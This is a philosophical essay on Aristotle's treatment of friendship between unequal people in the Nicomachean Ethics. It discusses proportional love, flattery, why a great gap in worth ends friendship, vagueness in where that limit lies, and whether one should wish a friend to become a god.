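Konstan points out that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defines loving someone as wishing him good things for his own sake and doing one's best to bring them about. Konstan concludes that Aristotle understands love as a settled intention. This weakens the complaint that nobody can love on demand, because people have more control over intentions than over feelings, and someone who cannot summon up warmth can still resolve to look after a friend. The definition also shows how a poor man could love a rich man more than he is loved in return, even if the rich man's gifts are larger. Each has to do only what he can, and the poor man may be trying much harder.

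Konstan's reading does not fully answer the objection. As he notes, Aristotle discusses love in the *Rhetoric* among the emotions, along with anger and pity. In Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that affection involves intensity and desire, which goodwill lacks, and people cannot produce intensity or desire just by deciding to.

Still, Aristotle could also reply that people love what they believe to be good, pleasant or useful, so someone who sees a friend's worth clearly will tend to love him in proportion to it. The rule would then be a standard for judging love, just as we can say that a man's fear should match the danger without ordering him to be afraid. This also fits Fortier's account of obligations in friendship, which he calls moral rather than legal because a friend acts from inclination and not from fear of punishment. Someone who loves too little falls short as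 a friend, but no court could order him to love more.

### The flatterer

Aristotle's description of the flatterer is close to his description of a good inferior friend. In chapter 8 he says that a flatterer is a friend in an inferior position, or someone who pretends to be one and to love more than he is loved. Most people enjoy flattery because they would rather be loved than love. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he adds that a friendship with an inferior lets the superior enjoy both being loved and being superior. A flatterer makes his victim seem to have both, so some people, especially the ambitious, value him more than a friend. A rule that inferiors should love more than they are loved might seem to encourage flattery.

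A flatterer may outwardly behave exactly like a devoted friend, but he breaks the rule of loving in proportion to worth in two ways. The rule requires love, and a flatterer who is only pretending wishes his victim no particular good. It also requires love to match the friend's real worth, and a flatterer treats a man who is slightly better as though he were vastly better.

Servility is a separate danger, because a person can sincerely love someone and still do whatever he is told. Aristotle says that good people neither ask their friends for degrading services nor provide them, and even prevent them. In Book 9 he also denies that anyone, even a father, has an unlimited claim on another person. He asks whether a sick man should obey his father or his doctor, and whether a voter choosing a general should prefer the best soldier. He adds that people do not offer all their sacrifices even to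 Zeus. An inferior friend can therefore love more than he is loved and still refuse a request.

These replies are strongest for friends of character. In a friendship of use, a courtier who praises his patron in return for money is hard to distinguish from the needy friend in chapter 14, who gives honour and receives gain. Aristotle could say that honour is a prize for virtue and doing good, so praise for merits the patron lacks is not really honour. But the patron may be unable to tell the difference, since by Aristotle's own account people overestimate their merits. Aristotle also says that those who want honour from good and knowledgeable people want to confirm their opinion of themselves. A man who depends on his patron's money is an unreliable source of such confirmation. So the rule rightly condemns the flatterer, but an exchange of honour for gain gives him an opportunity that an exchange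 between equals would not.

### Whether the superior may care less

If the better friend should receive more love than he gives, he might conclude that he need not care much about the other. Aristotle comes close to saying so in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he writes that it is right for the superior to love less "or not at all". Arum takes him to mean that the inferior owes the superior love but is owed none in return. This is hard to reconcile with defining friendship as mutual goodwill, though less so in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where unequals have a friendship without being friends.

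The *Nicomachean Ethics* states the rule without "or not at all", and its version requires less indifference from the superior friend than it first appears to. It requires only that the inferior friend love more than the superior does. A father may love his son very much, provided that the son loves him still more. The superior must also provide more of the practical help, so he cannot use his position as an excuse for doing little.

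Aristotle thinks that in practice superiors often love more than they are loved. In Book 9 he asks why benefactors seem to love the people they help more than those people love them. He answers that the person helped is in a way the benefactor's work, and that benefactors love this work as artists love theirs, especially poets, who love their poems as parents love their children. He adds that giving is noble, while receiving is at most profitable, and that people love more whatever they have worked hard for. Others say that a benefactor is like a creditor, who wants his debtor to stay alive so that he can pay. Aristotle admits that this is not untrue to human nature, but he thinks there is a deeper reason, since benefactors love even people from whom they will never get anything back.

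This creates a problem for the formula. Suppose a father and son have worths of 3 and 1, and the father loves his son with two units and gets one back. Raising the son's love to six units or lowering the father's to a third of a unit would restore the right ratio equally well. The *Eudemian Ethics* mentions that people would think it more just for the one who has received the benefit to love more, but Aristotle does not advise benefactors to love less to bring this about.

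Chapter 8 suggests why he would not. If loving is the virtue of friends, a father who loved his son less to correct the ratio would become a worse friend, and his son would gain nothing. It would be better for the son to love more. But then the inferior, who should love more, seems to be the better friend. Aristotle would presumably answer that the virtue lies in loving people as they deserve, so a superior who loves less than he is loved can have it as fully as the inferior does. On that view, however, a father who loves his son far more than the ratio allows is making a mistake, and Aristotle never says that he is.

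## Why a great distance ends friendship

In VIII.7 Aristotle connects the failure of friendship at a great distance with its need for numerical equality, but he does not explain why the distance ends the friendship. A god might still love a human being despite the difference between them. Other chapters of Books VIII and IX suggest four explanations: the two cannot share a life, the inferior cannot give enough back, the superior finds too little to love in the inferior, or they have nothing in common. More than one may be true, but they rule out different friendships, and each faces a hard case.

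### They cannot share a life

Aristotle comes closest to giving his own reason in IX.3, where he asks what should happen when one friend stays the same and the other becomes much better. He answers that the better one cannot go on treating the other as a friend, and that this is clearest when the interval is great, which is almost the wording of VIII.7. His example is two childhood friends, one of whom grows up while the other keeps the mind of a child. They no longer approve of or enjoy the same things, and their tastes do not agree even about each other. So they cannot spend their lives together, which friendship requires.

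Aristotle says a man who has outgrown a friend should still remember how close they were and favour him over a stranger, unless extreme wickedness parted them.

Unlike a disparity in worth, physical distance by itself only interrupts what friends do together, and friends in different cities could resume their old life if one of them moved. Living next door might not help the childhood friends, because friends who live together must enjoy the same things, as Aristotle says in chapter 5 of Book 8. He adds that even supremely happy people, who need no help from friends, want to spend their days with them. A superior who lacks nothing could therefore still want company, but only company he enjoyed.

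Aquinas mentions the shared life when he explains the example of the gods. In section 1634 of his commentary on *Book VIII*, he writes that the gods greatly surpass human beings in all good things and "hence" do not maintain friendship with them "so as to converse and live with them". He links the lack of friendship to the lack of conversation, but he does not clearly make one the cause of the other. He may mean only that the gods' superiority prevents both.

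Aristotle addresses why friendship needs a shared life in chapter 9 of Book 9, where he asks why a happy person needs friends. Kim (2021), in *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics ix 9 on Why the Happy Person Needs Friends*, reconstructs his first main argument as follows. Happiness consists in activity, and a good person enjoys contemplating good actions that are his own. But people can observe their neighbours better than themselves, so a good person needs good friends, whose actions are in a way his own and which he can observe. Friedman (2021), in *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue*, likewise holds that friends need shared activity because each comes to reflect on herself by watching and talking with the other. She adds that the friend must be an independent person who acts well of her own accord.

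If this is what a shared life is for, friends must be fairly close in ability and goodness. A general who wants to understand how he conducts a campaign will learn little from watching a recruit drill. Aristotle says at the end of Book 9 that good friends make each other better through what they do together, and take on the qualities they approve of in each other. The recruit might improve in this way, but he and the general would first need enough in common to do things together. The childhood friends no longer have that much in common.

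A king who lives among courtiers is a harder case. He eats, hunts and talks with them every day, so if living together were enough for friendship, they would all be his friends. Some of them may be, because Aristotle denies friendship with kings only to people very far beneath them, and many courtiers are noblemen. But the king's barber also sees him every morning, and may know his moods better than any nobleman does. Aristotle can exclude the barber by defining living together strictly. In chapter 9 of Book 9, in Ross's translation, he says that for human beings it means sharing conversation and thought, not feeding in the same place as cattle do. A barber who agrees with whatever the king says does not share thought with him, and so does not live with him in this sense.

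This reply bases the explanation on what two people do together, but some people of very different rank do a good deal together. Aristotle says in the last chapter of Book 9 that friends spend their days on whatever they love most, such as drinking, dice, exercise, hunting or philosophy. A king and a groom who both love hunting could spend their days hunting together and might enjoy each other's company. Theirs would be a friendship of pleasure rather than a complete one, but VIII.7 appears to exclude it too. Aristotle could say that the groom is never free to contradict the king or ride ahead of him. That is often true, but it depends on how kings behave, and a more relaxed king might have the groom for a friend.

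Friendships of use are a further difficulty because they never included a shared life, so being unable to share one cannot end them. In chapter 3 of Book 8, Aristotle says that friends of this kind do not spend much time together and sometimes do not even find each other pleasant.

### The inferior cannot give enough back

Friendship may fail across a great distance because the inferior can never make a sufficient return. Kim (2021), in *Aristotle on Friendship and the Lovable*, describes Aristotelian friendship as an equal exchange, in which each friend provides something the other finds good or pleasant. Aristotle ends his discussion of the childhood friends by saying that he has dealt with the matter before, and Kim takes this to refer to VIII.7, the other passage about a great interval. On this view, the friends part because one of them can no longer give enough in return.

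The rule of proportional affection shows how this might happen. Suppose the superior has a thousand times the inferior's worth. Then

love the inferior gives = 1,000 × love the superior gives

Suppose an ordinary friend gives one unit of love and the most devoted human being can give ten. If the superior loves as an ordinary friend does, the inferior must give a thousand units, a hundred times what anyone can give. If the inferior gives all ten, the superior should give only a hundredth of a unit. That would satisfy the rule, but a spectator probably cares more than that about a runner he has never met, and Aristotle does not count the spectator as a friend.

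The same reasoning works for any figures. Let *r* be the ratio of the friends' worth, *C* the most love a human being can give, and *m* the least love that still makes someone a friend. The superior has to give at least *m*, so the inferior has to give at least *r* times *m*. He can do so only if

*r* × *m* ≤ *C*, or in other words *r* ≤ *C* / *m*

If *C* is ten units and *m* is half a unit, friendship stops when one person is worth more than twenty times as much as the other. Aristotle gives no such numbers, and nobody could measure them. But the inequality solves the problem in VIII.7 of how a rule that holds at every ratio could fail at a great one, if we assume that human love has an upper limit and that friendship requires a minimum amount of love. Both assumptions are plausible, and Aristotle accepts something like the second when he says that goodwill is only the beginning of friendship.

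The main evidence against this explanation is Aristotle's principle, in Book 8, chapter 14, that friends need only repay what they can, as people do with gods and parents. If an inadequate return were enough to end a friendship, no child could be friends with a parent. One could answer that Aristotle is talking about honour and services, and that a son who cannot repay the gift of life may still be able to love his father as much as he should. But when the superior's worth is a thousand times greater, the inferior falls short in love as well. Aristotle does not say whether a superior who accepts too little honour could also accept too little love, but nothing in the chapter rules it out.

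Some mothers receive no love from their children. In Book 8, chapter 8, Aristotle describes women who give their children to others to bring up. They love the children as long as they know how they are getting on, and they do not ask for the children's love if they cannot both love and be loved. They seem content to see the children do well, even though the children, out of ignorance, give them nothing that a mother is owed. By the rule of proportion the mother, as the superior, should receive more love than she gives, but she continues to love her children while receiving none.

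The case of these mothers shows that a superior can love someone who gives nothing back, but it need not show that friendship can do without a return. Aquinas explains that the children do not know these women are their mothers. Friends have to know of each other's goodwill, so mother and child are not friends by Aristotle's definition, however much she loves. A human being who loved a god would give something back, though not enough, and a god as generous as these mothers could presumably overlook the shortfall.

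Leunissen (2023) would object to using the mothers as a model. She argues that Aristotle is not praising them and that he bases their love on instincts women share with other animals, not on choice. She sees this as part of a common Greek habit of likening women to animals. Aristotle says in chapter 5 that the mutual love of friends involves choice, so a purely instinctive love would tell us little about how a god or a king might love. But he cites the mothers as evidence that friendship consists more in loving than in being loved, which they could not be if their love had nothing to do with the love of friends. Leunissen may well be right about where Aristotle thinks a mother's love comes from, but he still needs it to resemble friendship in not depending on a return.

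### The inferior offers too little to love

If a superior can love without being loved in return, he may still need something to love. Aristotle holds that people love only what is lovable, meaning what is good, pleasant or useful. Kim argues that this principle makes all friendship in some sense egoistic, including friendship between good people. Aristotle asks whether people love what is good or what is good for themselves, and answers that each person loves what appears good for himself. Kim takes "good for himself" to mean contributing to the person's own happiness.

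Kim then argues that this contribution is the purpose of loving, not only its cause. His evidence is Aristotle's view of how friendships should end. If a friend turns wicked, a good man tries to help him as long as he can be reformed, and leaves him if he is incurable. Whether somebody is curable depends on what he will be like later. Kim concludes that the good man looks ahead to what the friendship can still contribute, rather than loving simply in response to goodness he has already seen.

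If this is right, a god who lacks nothing has no reason to love a human being, because nobody can add to such a god's happiness. A person might find the god supremely lovable, but friendship has to be mutual, and the god would not love him back. The best men might find nothing to love in worthless people for the same reason.

Kim's reading is controversial because many commentators want to find in Aristotle a concern for others that does not depend on one's own happiness. They could drop the egoism but keep the link between love and the lovable, so that a good person would love goodness in others whether or not he gained from it. But a decent human being has some goodness, so a god could love him a little. This weaker view implies that love should fade as the distance grows, but does not explain why it should stop. Kim's reading does explain that, though only where the inferior contributes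 nothing to the superior's happiness.

Kings do not fit that condition well. Even a powerful king needs soldiers, farmers and cooks, so he has some reason to value people far beneath him, if only for their usefulness.

Newborn children raise a different problem. They have no virtue and are no use to anyone, and their parents surpass them in wisdom and strength by more than a king surpasses a labourer. Yet Aristotle says in chapter 12 of Book 8 that parents love their children from birth, while children come to love their parents only later, when they have gained some understanding or can at least recognise their parents by the senses. His explanation is that what someone produces belongs to him, as a tooth or a hair does, and that parents love their children as "other selves" who exist separately.

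Kim answers that parents value the child as their own product, because it plays a part in their activity, much as a craftsman's work does in his. The newborn therefore contributes to their happiness, which preserves the principle that people love only the lovable. But on this account, being lovable does not depend on having worth. A baby with no merit is lovable to its parents because it is theirs, so a superior can have reason to love someone far inferior. A god who had made human beings would have the same reason to love them.

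One could say instead that parents love what the child will become. Most children grow up and close the gap with their parents, whereas the companion who kept a child's mind never caught up with his friend. This explanation would fit Kim's view that friends look ahead. But Aristotle does not use it in chapter 12, where his reasons all concern the child's origin and how long the parents have loved it.

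### They have nothing in common

In chapter 11 of Book 8, Aristotle says that ruler and ruled have no friendship under a tyranny because they have nothing in common, and that they have no justice for the same reason. This explanation mentions neither love nor worth. He compares ruler and ruled with a craftsman and his tool, the soul and the body, and a master and his slave. In each pair the user benefits what it uses, as a craftsman does when he sharpens a chisel. But a craftsman is not friends with his chisel, and Aristotle adds that nobody is friends with a horse or an ox either.

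Aristotle calls a slave a "living tool" and concludes that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being. His reason is that some justice seems to exist between any human being and anyone else who can share in a system of law or be a party to an agreement, and friendship is possible where there is justice. The possibility of friendship here depends on an ability that someone either has or lacks, and a chisel lacks it however well a craftsman looks after it.

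This explanation works well for the gods. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says it would be ridiculous to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits. If gods take no part in agreements, they share no justice with human beings, and so no friendship, regardless of how much better than us they are.

The passage takes slavery for granted. Aristotle says that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being. He does not ask whether someone who can share in law and make agreements ought to be anybody's property, and in the *Politics* he defends the view that some people are slaves by nature. Modern readers will reject this, and the chapter itself gives them a reason to. If a slave can make agreements, he differs from a tool in the respect that Aristotle says matters for justice. The distance between him and his master then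 comes from how the master treats him, and the master could end it by freeing him, whereas nobody could remove the distance between a human being and a god in this way.

The example of master and slave is also a problem for explaining VIII.7 by what people have in common. Few Greeks were further apart in standing than a master and his slave, yet Aristotle says that these two can be friends as human beings. A king and his lowest subject are also both human, as are a wise man and a worthless one, and the king and his subject live under the same laws. If being human is enough to make friendship possible, both pairs should be able to be friends, but in VIII.7 Aristotle treats the interval between them as preventing it.

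Having things in common may be a matter of degree, since Aristotle says people have more in common in democracies than under tyrants. A king and his lowest subject would then have only a little in common. This reduces the conflict between the two chapters but doesn't remove it, because people with a little in common should have a slight friendship, and in VIII.7 Aristotle allows the king and his subject none.

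### Which explanation fits kings and the wise

The example of the gods does not help us choose between these explanations, since all four apply to it fairly well. Kings are a more useful example. A king has law and humanity in common with his subjects, needs their work, and can accept honour in return for his help, but he does not share a life with the lowest of them. They do not talk things over or pursue the same ends together, and if the king only gives them orders or looks after their welfare, that is not a shared life. The best and wisest men are in much the same position. A worthless person could honour a wise man and be useful to him, but the two would enjoy and approve of different things, as the grown man and his childish companion do.

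The lack of a shared life therefore fits Aristotle's three examples best, and it is the only one of the four explanations that he explicitly connects to a great interval. It also fits what he says about equality. Kim points out that the activity friends share is equal and reciprocal, unlike charity or teaching, so people who are too unequal to take part on the same terms cannot share it. The explanation remains weakest for the king who hunts with his groom and for friendships of use. Aristotle may have been thinking mainly of closer friendships when he wrote VIII.7, although he does not restrict the claim to them.

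If a great distance ends friendship by keeping two people from talking, acting and enjoying things together, Aristotle rules out fewer friendships than he seems to. A difference in wealth or power would end a friendship only if it had that effect, and someone could still have a friendship of use with a person far above him. If the reason were instead that the inferior cannot make an adequate return, a large enough gap in any good would end every kind of friendship, however well the two got on. If the reason were that the superior finds nothing to love in the inferior, the claim would apply only to those who have nothing to offer him. If it were that the two have nothing in common, no human being would be too far above another to be his friend, and the claim would cover only friendship with gods, animals, tools and perhaps an artificial intelligence.

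## Where the limit lies

Aristotle concedes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1159a3–5) that nobody can say exactly how far apart two people may be and still be friends. Friendship survives the loss of a great deal, he says, but not a distance like that between a human and a god.

Aristotle does not say what friends can lose and still be friends; the Greek has only "many things". In Rackham's translation, a single gap keeps widening while the friendship lasts. Aquinas, in *Friendship*, his commentary on Book VIII, thinks of something more like a list, since he says that one friend may lack many qualities that the other has. On his reading, the number of missing goods matters as well as the size of the gap. The example of a god does not help us choose between these readings, because a god is both far above human beings and above them in every respect.

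### The heap of corn

Rackham suggests in a note that "many things" alludes to an old paradox about a heap of corn:

1. Ten thousand grains make a heap.
2. If some number of grains makes a heap, one grain fewer still makes a heap.
3. So a single grain makes a heap.

Anyone who accepts the second premise can reach the absurd conclusion by applying it 9,999 times. Rackham cites the Roman poet Horace, who used the same reasoning to tease people who admired only old poets. If a poet must be dead for a hundred years to count as a classic, he asked, what about one who is a month short?

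The allusion is possible but uncertain. Later writers credited the paradox to Eubulides of Miletus, a contemporary and critic of Aristotle, so Aristotle could have known it. But the paradox depends on removing one grain at a time, and Aristotle mentions only the loss of many things. Whether or not he had the heap in mind, someone could use the same reasoning against him:

1. Two people of equal worth can be friends.
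2. If two people can be friends at some distance, they can be friends at a very slightly greater distance.
3. So a human being can be friends with a god.

Aristotle accepts the first statement and denies the third, so he has to reject the second. Yet the second looks true at every step, because nobody loses a friend just because the friend has inherited one more coin or learned one more theorem.

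Aristotle does not explain where the reasoning goes wrong, and philosophers still disagree about it. Some think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, though nobody can discover it. Others think that in borderline cases no hidden fact settles whether a collection is a heap. Aristotle's remark is compatible with both views. But he also holds that statements about feelings and actions can only be as definite as their subject, which suggests that he would prefer the second view and place the vagueness in friendship itself, not merely in our knowledge of it.

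On either view, friendship can have a limit even if that limit is vague. One grain is clearly not a heap, even if we are unsure whether three hundred grains are. The illustrative figures for love put the limit at a ratio of twenty, because ten units was the most anyone could give and friendship required at least half a unit. If that minimum is instead vague, so that people could reasonably put it anywhere from a quarter of a unit to a whole one, the limit falls somewhere between ten and forty. Everyone should then agree that friendship is possible at a ratio of five and impossible at a ratio of a thousand, but at a ratio of twenty-five they may disagree without either side being mistaken.

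Because the limit is vague, Aristotle can use his claim to deny that a human being and a god are friends, but not to settle whether a general can be friends with one of his soldiers. For cases in between, he can only recommend judgment, as he does in IX.2 when he discusses what we owe to different people. He says there that an exact rule is hard to lay down, but that we must not shirk the task and should decide as well as we can.

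Aristotle says in VIII.9 that friendships vary in degree, since brothers and comrades have everything in common and other friends have less. This doesn't support the objection that friendship merely fades with distance and never ends. Something that varies in degree can still run out, as a fire does when it burns lower and lower, even if nobody can name the moment it ends.

### Which goods matter

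Aristotle says that the great interval can be in virtue, vice, wealth "or anything else". He can hardly mean this literally, since nobody thinks that a large difference in height rules out friendship. He must mean goods that bear on what people merit. Even some wide gaps in these goods seem to do a friendship no harm.

In VIII.6 Aristotle says that rulers choose witty friends for amusement and clever friends to carry out orders, and seldom find both qualities in one person. He does not think highly of these friendships, because rulers do not look for pleasant friends who are also good, or for friends who are useful for noble purposes. But he still calls them friendships, although a wit at court has far less power than the prince he entertains. A large gap in power therefore does not rule out friendships of use or pleasure.

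The same is true of the friendships of use between rich and poor, or learned and ignorant, in VIII.8. Aristotle suggests there that opposites really want a state between the two, rather than each other. A dry thing needs to become less dry, not wet. Likewise, a poor man who befriends a rich one wants enough money, but need not want to resemble him. The gap between them gives the poor man his reason for the friendship. Aquinas points out that friendship based on virtue cannot work like this, because it depends on the friends being as alike as possible.

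A large gap probably ends a friendship only if it is in whatever the two people love each other for. Friends of character cannot be very far apart in goodness, but one may be much richer than the other. A difference in learning matters to friends of pleasure only if it makes them dull to each other. Aristotle never states this principle, but it fits his examples better than the idea that a large gap in any good ends every friendship.

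It is harder to explain why Aristotle includes wealth in his list. Good people do not love each other for their money, and a difference in wealth often helps friendships of use. The most likely explanation comes from VIII.6, where he says that very prosperous people do not need useful friends, although they still want pleasant ones. A moderately rich man may need a poor man's labour or vote. If he becomes so rich that he needs nothing the poor man can supply, he no longer has a reason for their friendship of use. The poor man could still remain his friend by being good company.

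### One more powerful, the other better

Aristotle says in VIII.6 (1158a33–36) that a good man befriends a more powerful one only if the more powerful man also surpasses him in virtue. This implies that when two people each surpass the other in something, their advantages do not cancel out.

Ross, Rackham and Aquinas all take Aristotle's sentence to require that the powerful man also surpass the good man in virtue. Some readers have taken it the other way round. In the English version of Aristotle that accompanies Aquinas's commentary, the good man has to surpass the powerful man in virtue. A marginal note to an online edition of Ross's translation likewise says that a man of lower status can preserve equality by having greater virtue. But Aristotle goes on to say that powerful men of the required kind are rare. This would be a strange remark if he meant powerful men who are less virtuous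 than a good man, since such men have always been common.

Proportional affection shows why mixed advantages cause trouble. Suppose that a ruler has three times the power of a good man, who has three times the ruler's virtue. Let *g* be the love the good man gives and *r* the love the ruler gives. If power determines who should receive more, then

*g* = 3*r*

If virtue determines it, then

*r* = 3*g*

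Putting the second equation into the first gives *g* = 9*g*, so *g* and *r* must both be zero, and the two conditions hold only if neither man loves the other. If the ruler also had three times the good man's virtue, both conditions would be *g* = 3*r*, and love in that proportion would satisfy them.

The difficulty disappears if the two men can combine power and virtue into a single score. Each would then be ahead by the same factor, and they should love each other equally. Aristotle's verdict suggests that he did not think they could do this. In the notes to his translation of Aristotle, C. D. C. Reeve explains a similar dispute in VIII.14 as a disagreement about the standard, with the good man measuring superiority by virtue and the benefactor by usefulness. Two such people can't agree on how much power is worth how much goodness, because each has a reason to prefer his own standard.

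Rackham and Aquinas differ about who is to blame. Rackham thinks that the good man gets more benefits from the powerful man than he can return, and could make up for this only by loving or respecting him more, which he cannot do for someone no better than himself. Aquinas blames the powerful man for not deferring to the other's goodness. So for Rackham the obstacle is permanent, whereas for Aquinas a modest ruler could remove it. The grammar slightly favours Rackham, because Aristotle describes the good man as surpassed in the first half of the sentence, and it is natural to take him as the subject of the second half too. But Aquinas's reading explains why real friendships between good subjects and humble rulers might occasionally succeed.

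Neither reading should exclude friendships of use. In VIII.4 Aristotle says that good men can be friends with bad men for use or pleasure, and in VIII.14 he lets one friend receive honour while the other receives gain. People who want different things from each other can trade unlike goods without deciding who is superior overall. An advantage in one respect can therefore make up for a disadvantage in another when friends exchange benefits, but apparently not when they love each other for their characters.

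This obstacle has little to do with how far apart the two men are. If each were ahead by only a tenth, the equations would give *g* = 1.21*g*, and the answer would still be zero. Aristotle may not have meant to apply the rule so strictly to small differences, which he thinks people can sometimes ignore. But in principle two nearly equal people can fail to become friends because each surpasses the other in something, while a man can befriend someone who surpasses him in everything. A father surpasses his young son in wisdom, strength, wealth and experience, and they are friends. Friendship with a god is therefore ruled out by how far the god is above us, not by his superiority in every good, which would even make it clear who should love whom more. Rackham's picture of one widening gap is thus a better guide to the limit than a list of missing qualities.

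### Friends who grow apart

In IX.3 (1165b23–36) Aristotle considers a gap that opens between people who are already friends. In his example, two childhood friends start as equals, but one keeps a child's mind while the other learns a little more each year, until they can't share a life. This is a heap paradox spread over time, since nobody could identify the day on which they stopped being friends.

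Aristotle is less definite here than he is about gods. On whether the better man should keep up the friendship, he says in Rackham's translation that "perhaps it is out of the question". The version printed in Aquinas's *Properties of Friendship*, his commentary on Book IX, omits the "perhaps" and has "No. He cannot." Rackham's is the safer guide to Aristotle's tone, because Aristotle goes on to say that the matter is *especially* clear when the gap is wide. He would have no reason to say "especially" if it were equally clear whatever the size of the gap.

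Aristotle asks about a friend who has become much better in virtue, but his example is a difference of mind, in which one friend still has the mind of a child. For Aristotle the two are connected, since full virtue requires practical wisdom, which children lack. The man with a child's mind may be kind and honest, but he cannot think through what a good life requires. It is less clear whether Aristotle would also expect friendship to fail between two adults of equally sound character if one became a brilliant astronomer. They could still admire the same actions and enjoy the same company.

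The childhood friends part over likes and dislikes, so Aristotle also provides a way to judge doubtful cases without measuring worth. Friends can ask whether they still enjoy the same things and each other's company. Reeve, like Kim, thinks the end of the passage refers back to the great interval in VIII.7, but he thinks it also refers to VIII.5, on living together. If he is right, Aristotle connected the size of the gap with this more practical test. The test is also vague, since tastes can partly overlap, but people know much more about whether they enjoy an evening together than about the ratio of their merits.

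Oddly, Aristotle doesn't advise the better man to help the other improve. He does recommend helping a friend who has turned bad but can still be reformed, and he ranks this above helping him with money. A friend who has merely failed to improve seems to deserve at least as much. Perhaps Aristotle assumes that someone who has reached adulthood with a child's mind will not develop further. But this fits only his extreme example, and many people who fall behind a friend could catch up with some help.

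Aristotle's allowance for past friendship in *Book 9* places a former friend between a friend and a stranger. This makes the vagueness of the limit less troubling in practice, because a man who is unsure whether an old companion is still his friend knows that he owes him more than he owes a stranger either way. But this obligation comes from their shared history and not from the companion's merit, so it does not arise between two people who have always been far apart, such as a king and a labourer who have never met.

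### The philosophy teacher and the newly rich friend

A teacher of philosophy and a beginner are a good test of this claim, because the gap between them may be very wide and Aristotle says in VIII.7 that people of no account are not friends with the wisest. Yet in IX.1 he uses such teachers as an example of giving for the recipient's own sake, which he connects with friendship based on virtue. He contrasts them with the sophists, professional teachers who took money in advance.

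A pupil cannot fully repay a teacher, just as people cannot fully repay their parents or the gods. Children can still be friends with their parents, but in VIII.7 Aristotle denies that human beings can be friends with gods. A debt too large to repay therefore does not show where the limit lies, and the pupil's debt does not put the teacher beyond it.

It matters more that teacher and pupil share an activity. In the Greek, Aristotle describes them as sharing in philosophy, and Aquinas compares this with how friends share virtue. A promising pupil is also not a person of no account, and the gap between him and his teacher should narrow as he learns. So the relationship can fall inside the limit, as a friendship of superiority that may become more equal. If the pupil only listened and never understood, he would receive a benefit without taking part in the activity. After many years he might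 be like the man who kept a child's mind.

A friend who becomes very rich is a harder case, because the gap opens suddenly and wealth is one of the goods Aristotle names. If the two were friends for usefulness, the rich one may no longer need the other. Aristotle would find it natural for them to part, since each loved only the advantage. If they were friends for pleasure, they can stay friends as long as they enjoy each other's company.

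A change of fortune doesn't alter what friends of character love in each other. In IX.3, Aristotle's reasons for ending a friendship include the loss of use or pleasure and changes in character, but not a change of fortune. He thinks the rich especially need friends. In VIII.1, he asks what use prosperity is without the chance to do good, which people do most of all for their friends.

Friends can also reduce a gap in wealth. Aristotle approves of the proverb that friends' goods are common property, and in IX.2 he says that we should share all our possessions with comrades. If the rich man does this, the gap largely disappears, whereas nobody can give a friend half of his wisdom. If he keeps everything and begins to live among other rich people, the friendship may well end, but more because of his conduct than because of the money. The newly rich friend is therefore inside the limit at first,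 and whether he stays there depends partly on what he does.

Sudden power is a more awkward case because Aristotle says in VIII.6 that a good man does not *become* the friend of a more powerful man who is no better than he is. Suppose that two equally good men are friends and one of them becomes king. The other should now love him more because of his power, but they should also love each other equally because they are equally good. Read strictly, Aristotle's rule would end the friendship as soon as one became king. But the rule mentions only becoming friends, and Aristotle may not have been thinking of old friends, who already know and trust each other and would have no need to settle again which of them deserves more.

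A more serious threat is that the new king and his friend may stop treating each other as they used to. Aristotle says in IX.2 that comrades should speak frankly to one another. If the king still wants to hear when he is wrong, and his friend still dares to tell him, they remain within the limit despite their difference in rank. If the friend starts agreeing with everything, he has become a courtier rather than a friend, even if the king is no better or wiser than before.

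## Whether to wish that a friend become a god

If nobody can be friends with a god, a man has a reason not to want his friend to become one. Aristotle raises this puzzle in the last lines of VIII.7 (1159a5–12). Four claims produce it:

1. Friends wish each other the greatest goods.
2. To be a god is the greatest good.
3. A man who became a god would be too far off to remain his friend's friend.
4. Friends are goods.

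By claims 1 and 2, a man wishes his friend to become a god. By claims 3 and 4, he would lose a good if the wish came true. That is not yet a contradiction, because people often wish for things that cost them something. The claims become inconsistent only with the help of another, which Aristotle leaves unstated:

5. Nobody wishes for something that would cost him so great a good.

Interpreters disagree about who suffers the loss, because in the Greek Aristotle writes only that "they" will no longer be friends to "them", and so will not be goods. Rackham thinks that the new gods lose their human friends, and explains in a note that wishing a friend a good that involves a loss of good is a contradiction in terms. This seems too strong. Someone can wish his friend a command overseas, knowing that the friend will miss his family, without contradicting himself. It is also hard to see what a god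 who has every good would miss. Aquinas thinks that the man who makes the wish suffers the loss, which fits better with Aristotle's later remark that people wish goods most of all for themselves.

The question of whether to wish that a friend become a god arises even if human beings can't become gods, because Aristotle says in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people can wish for impossible things, and his example is immortality. Flannery, in *Can an Aristotelian Consider Himself a Friend of God?*, reports that the second-century commentator Aspasius thought becoming a god impossible and held that a sensible man does not wish for the impossible. Aspasius therefore took Aristotle to be asking what such a man would wish if it were possible. Flannery thinks this is probably right.

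### Remaining the same person

Aristotle's main reply appeals to identity. A friend wishes his friend good for that friend's own sake, so the friend must remain whatever he is. Since he is a human being, one wishes him the greatest goods he can have as a human being. The reasoning seems to be that a man can benefit from something only if he still exists, and that a man who turned into a god would no longer exist. Becoming a god would therefore not be good for him, even if being a god is the greatest good there is. Aristotle keeps claim 1 by restricting it to goods that the friend could survive receiving.

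In IX.4 (1166a19–22) Aristotle applies the same condition to what people wish for themselves. Nobody would choose to have every good on condition of becoming someone else. He adds that God already possesses the good. The remark is compressed, but he probably means that if it were enough for somebody to have every good, we would have nothing left to wish for, since God already does. A man gains nothing from God's happiness, and he would gain nothing if a perfectly happy stranger took his place. Since a good man feels towards his friend as he does towards himself, he has no more reason to wish such a change on his friend than on himself.

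However, a great change does not always produce a different person. A newborn may grow up to be a philosopher, and his parents can wish this for his sake because he will still be the same person. Aristotle could answer that a child becomes a philosopher by developing as human beings do, whereas a friend who became a god would become a different kind of being.

Millgram (1987), in *Aristotle on Making Other Selves*, helps make this answer more exact by distinguishing two senses of "who someone is". In the stronger sense, saying who someone is picks out an individual, as a name does. In the weaker sense, it describes what is central to his character, which other people might share. Millgram argues that a good man's virtue is part of who he is in the weaker sense. If he became wicked, he would be a different sort of person but could still be the same individual. Millgram takes VIII.7 and IX.4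 to concern more radical changes, in which identity is lost.

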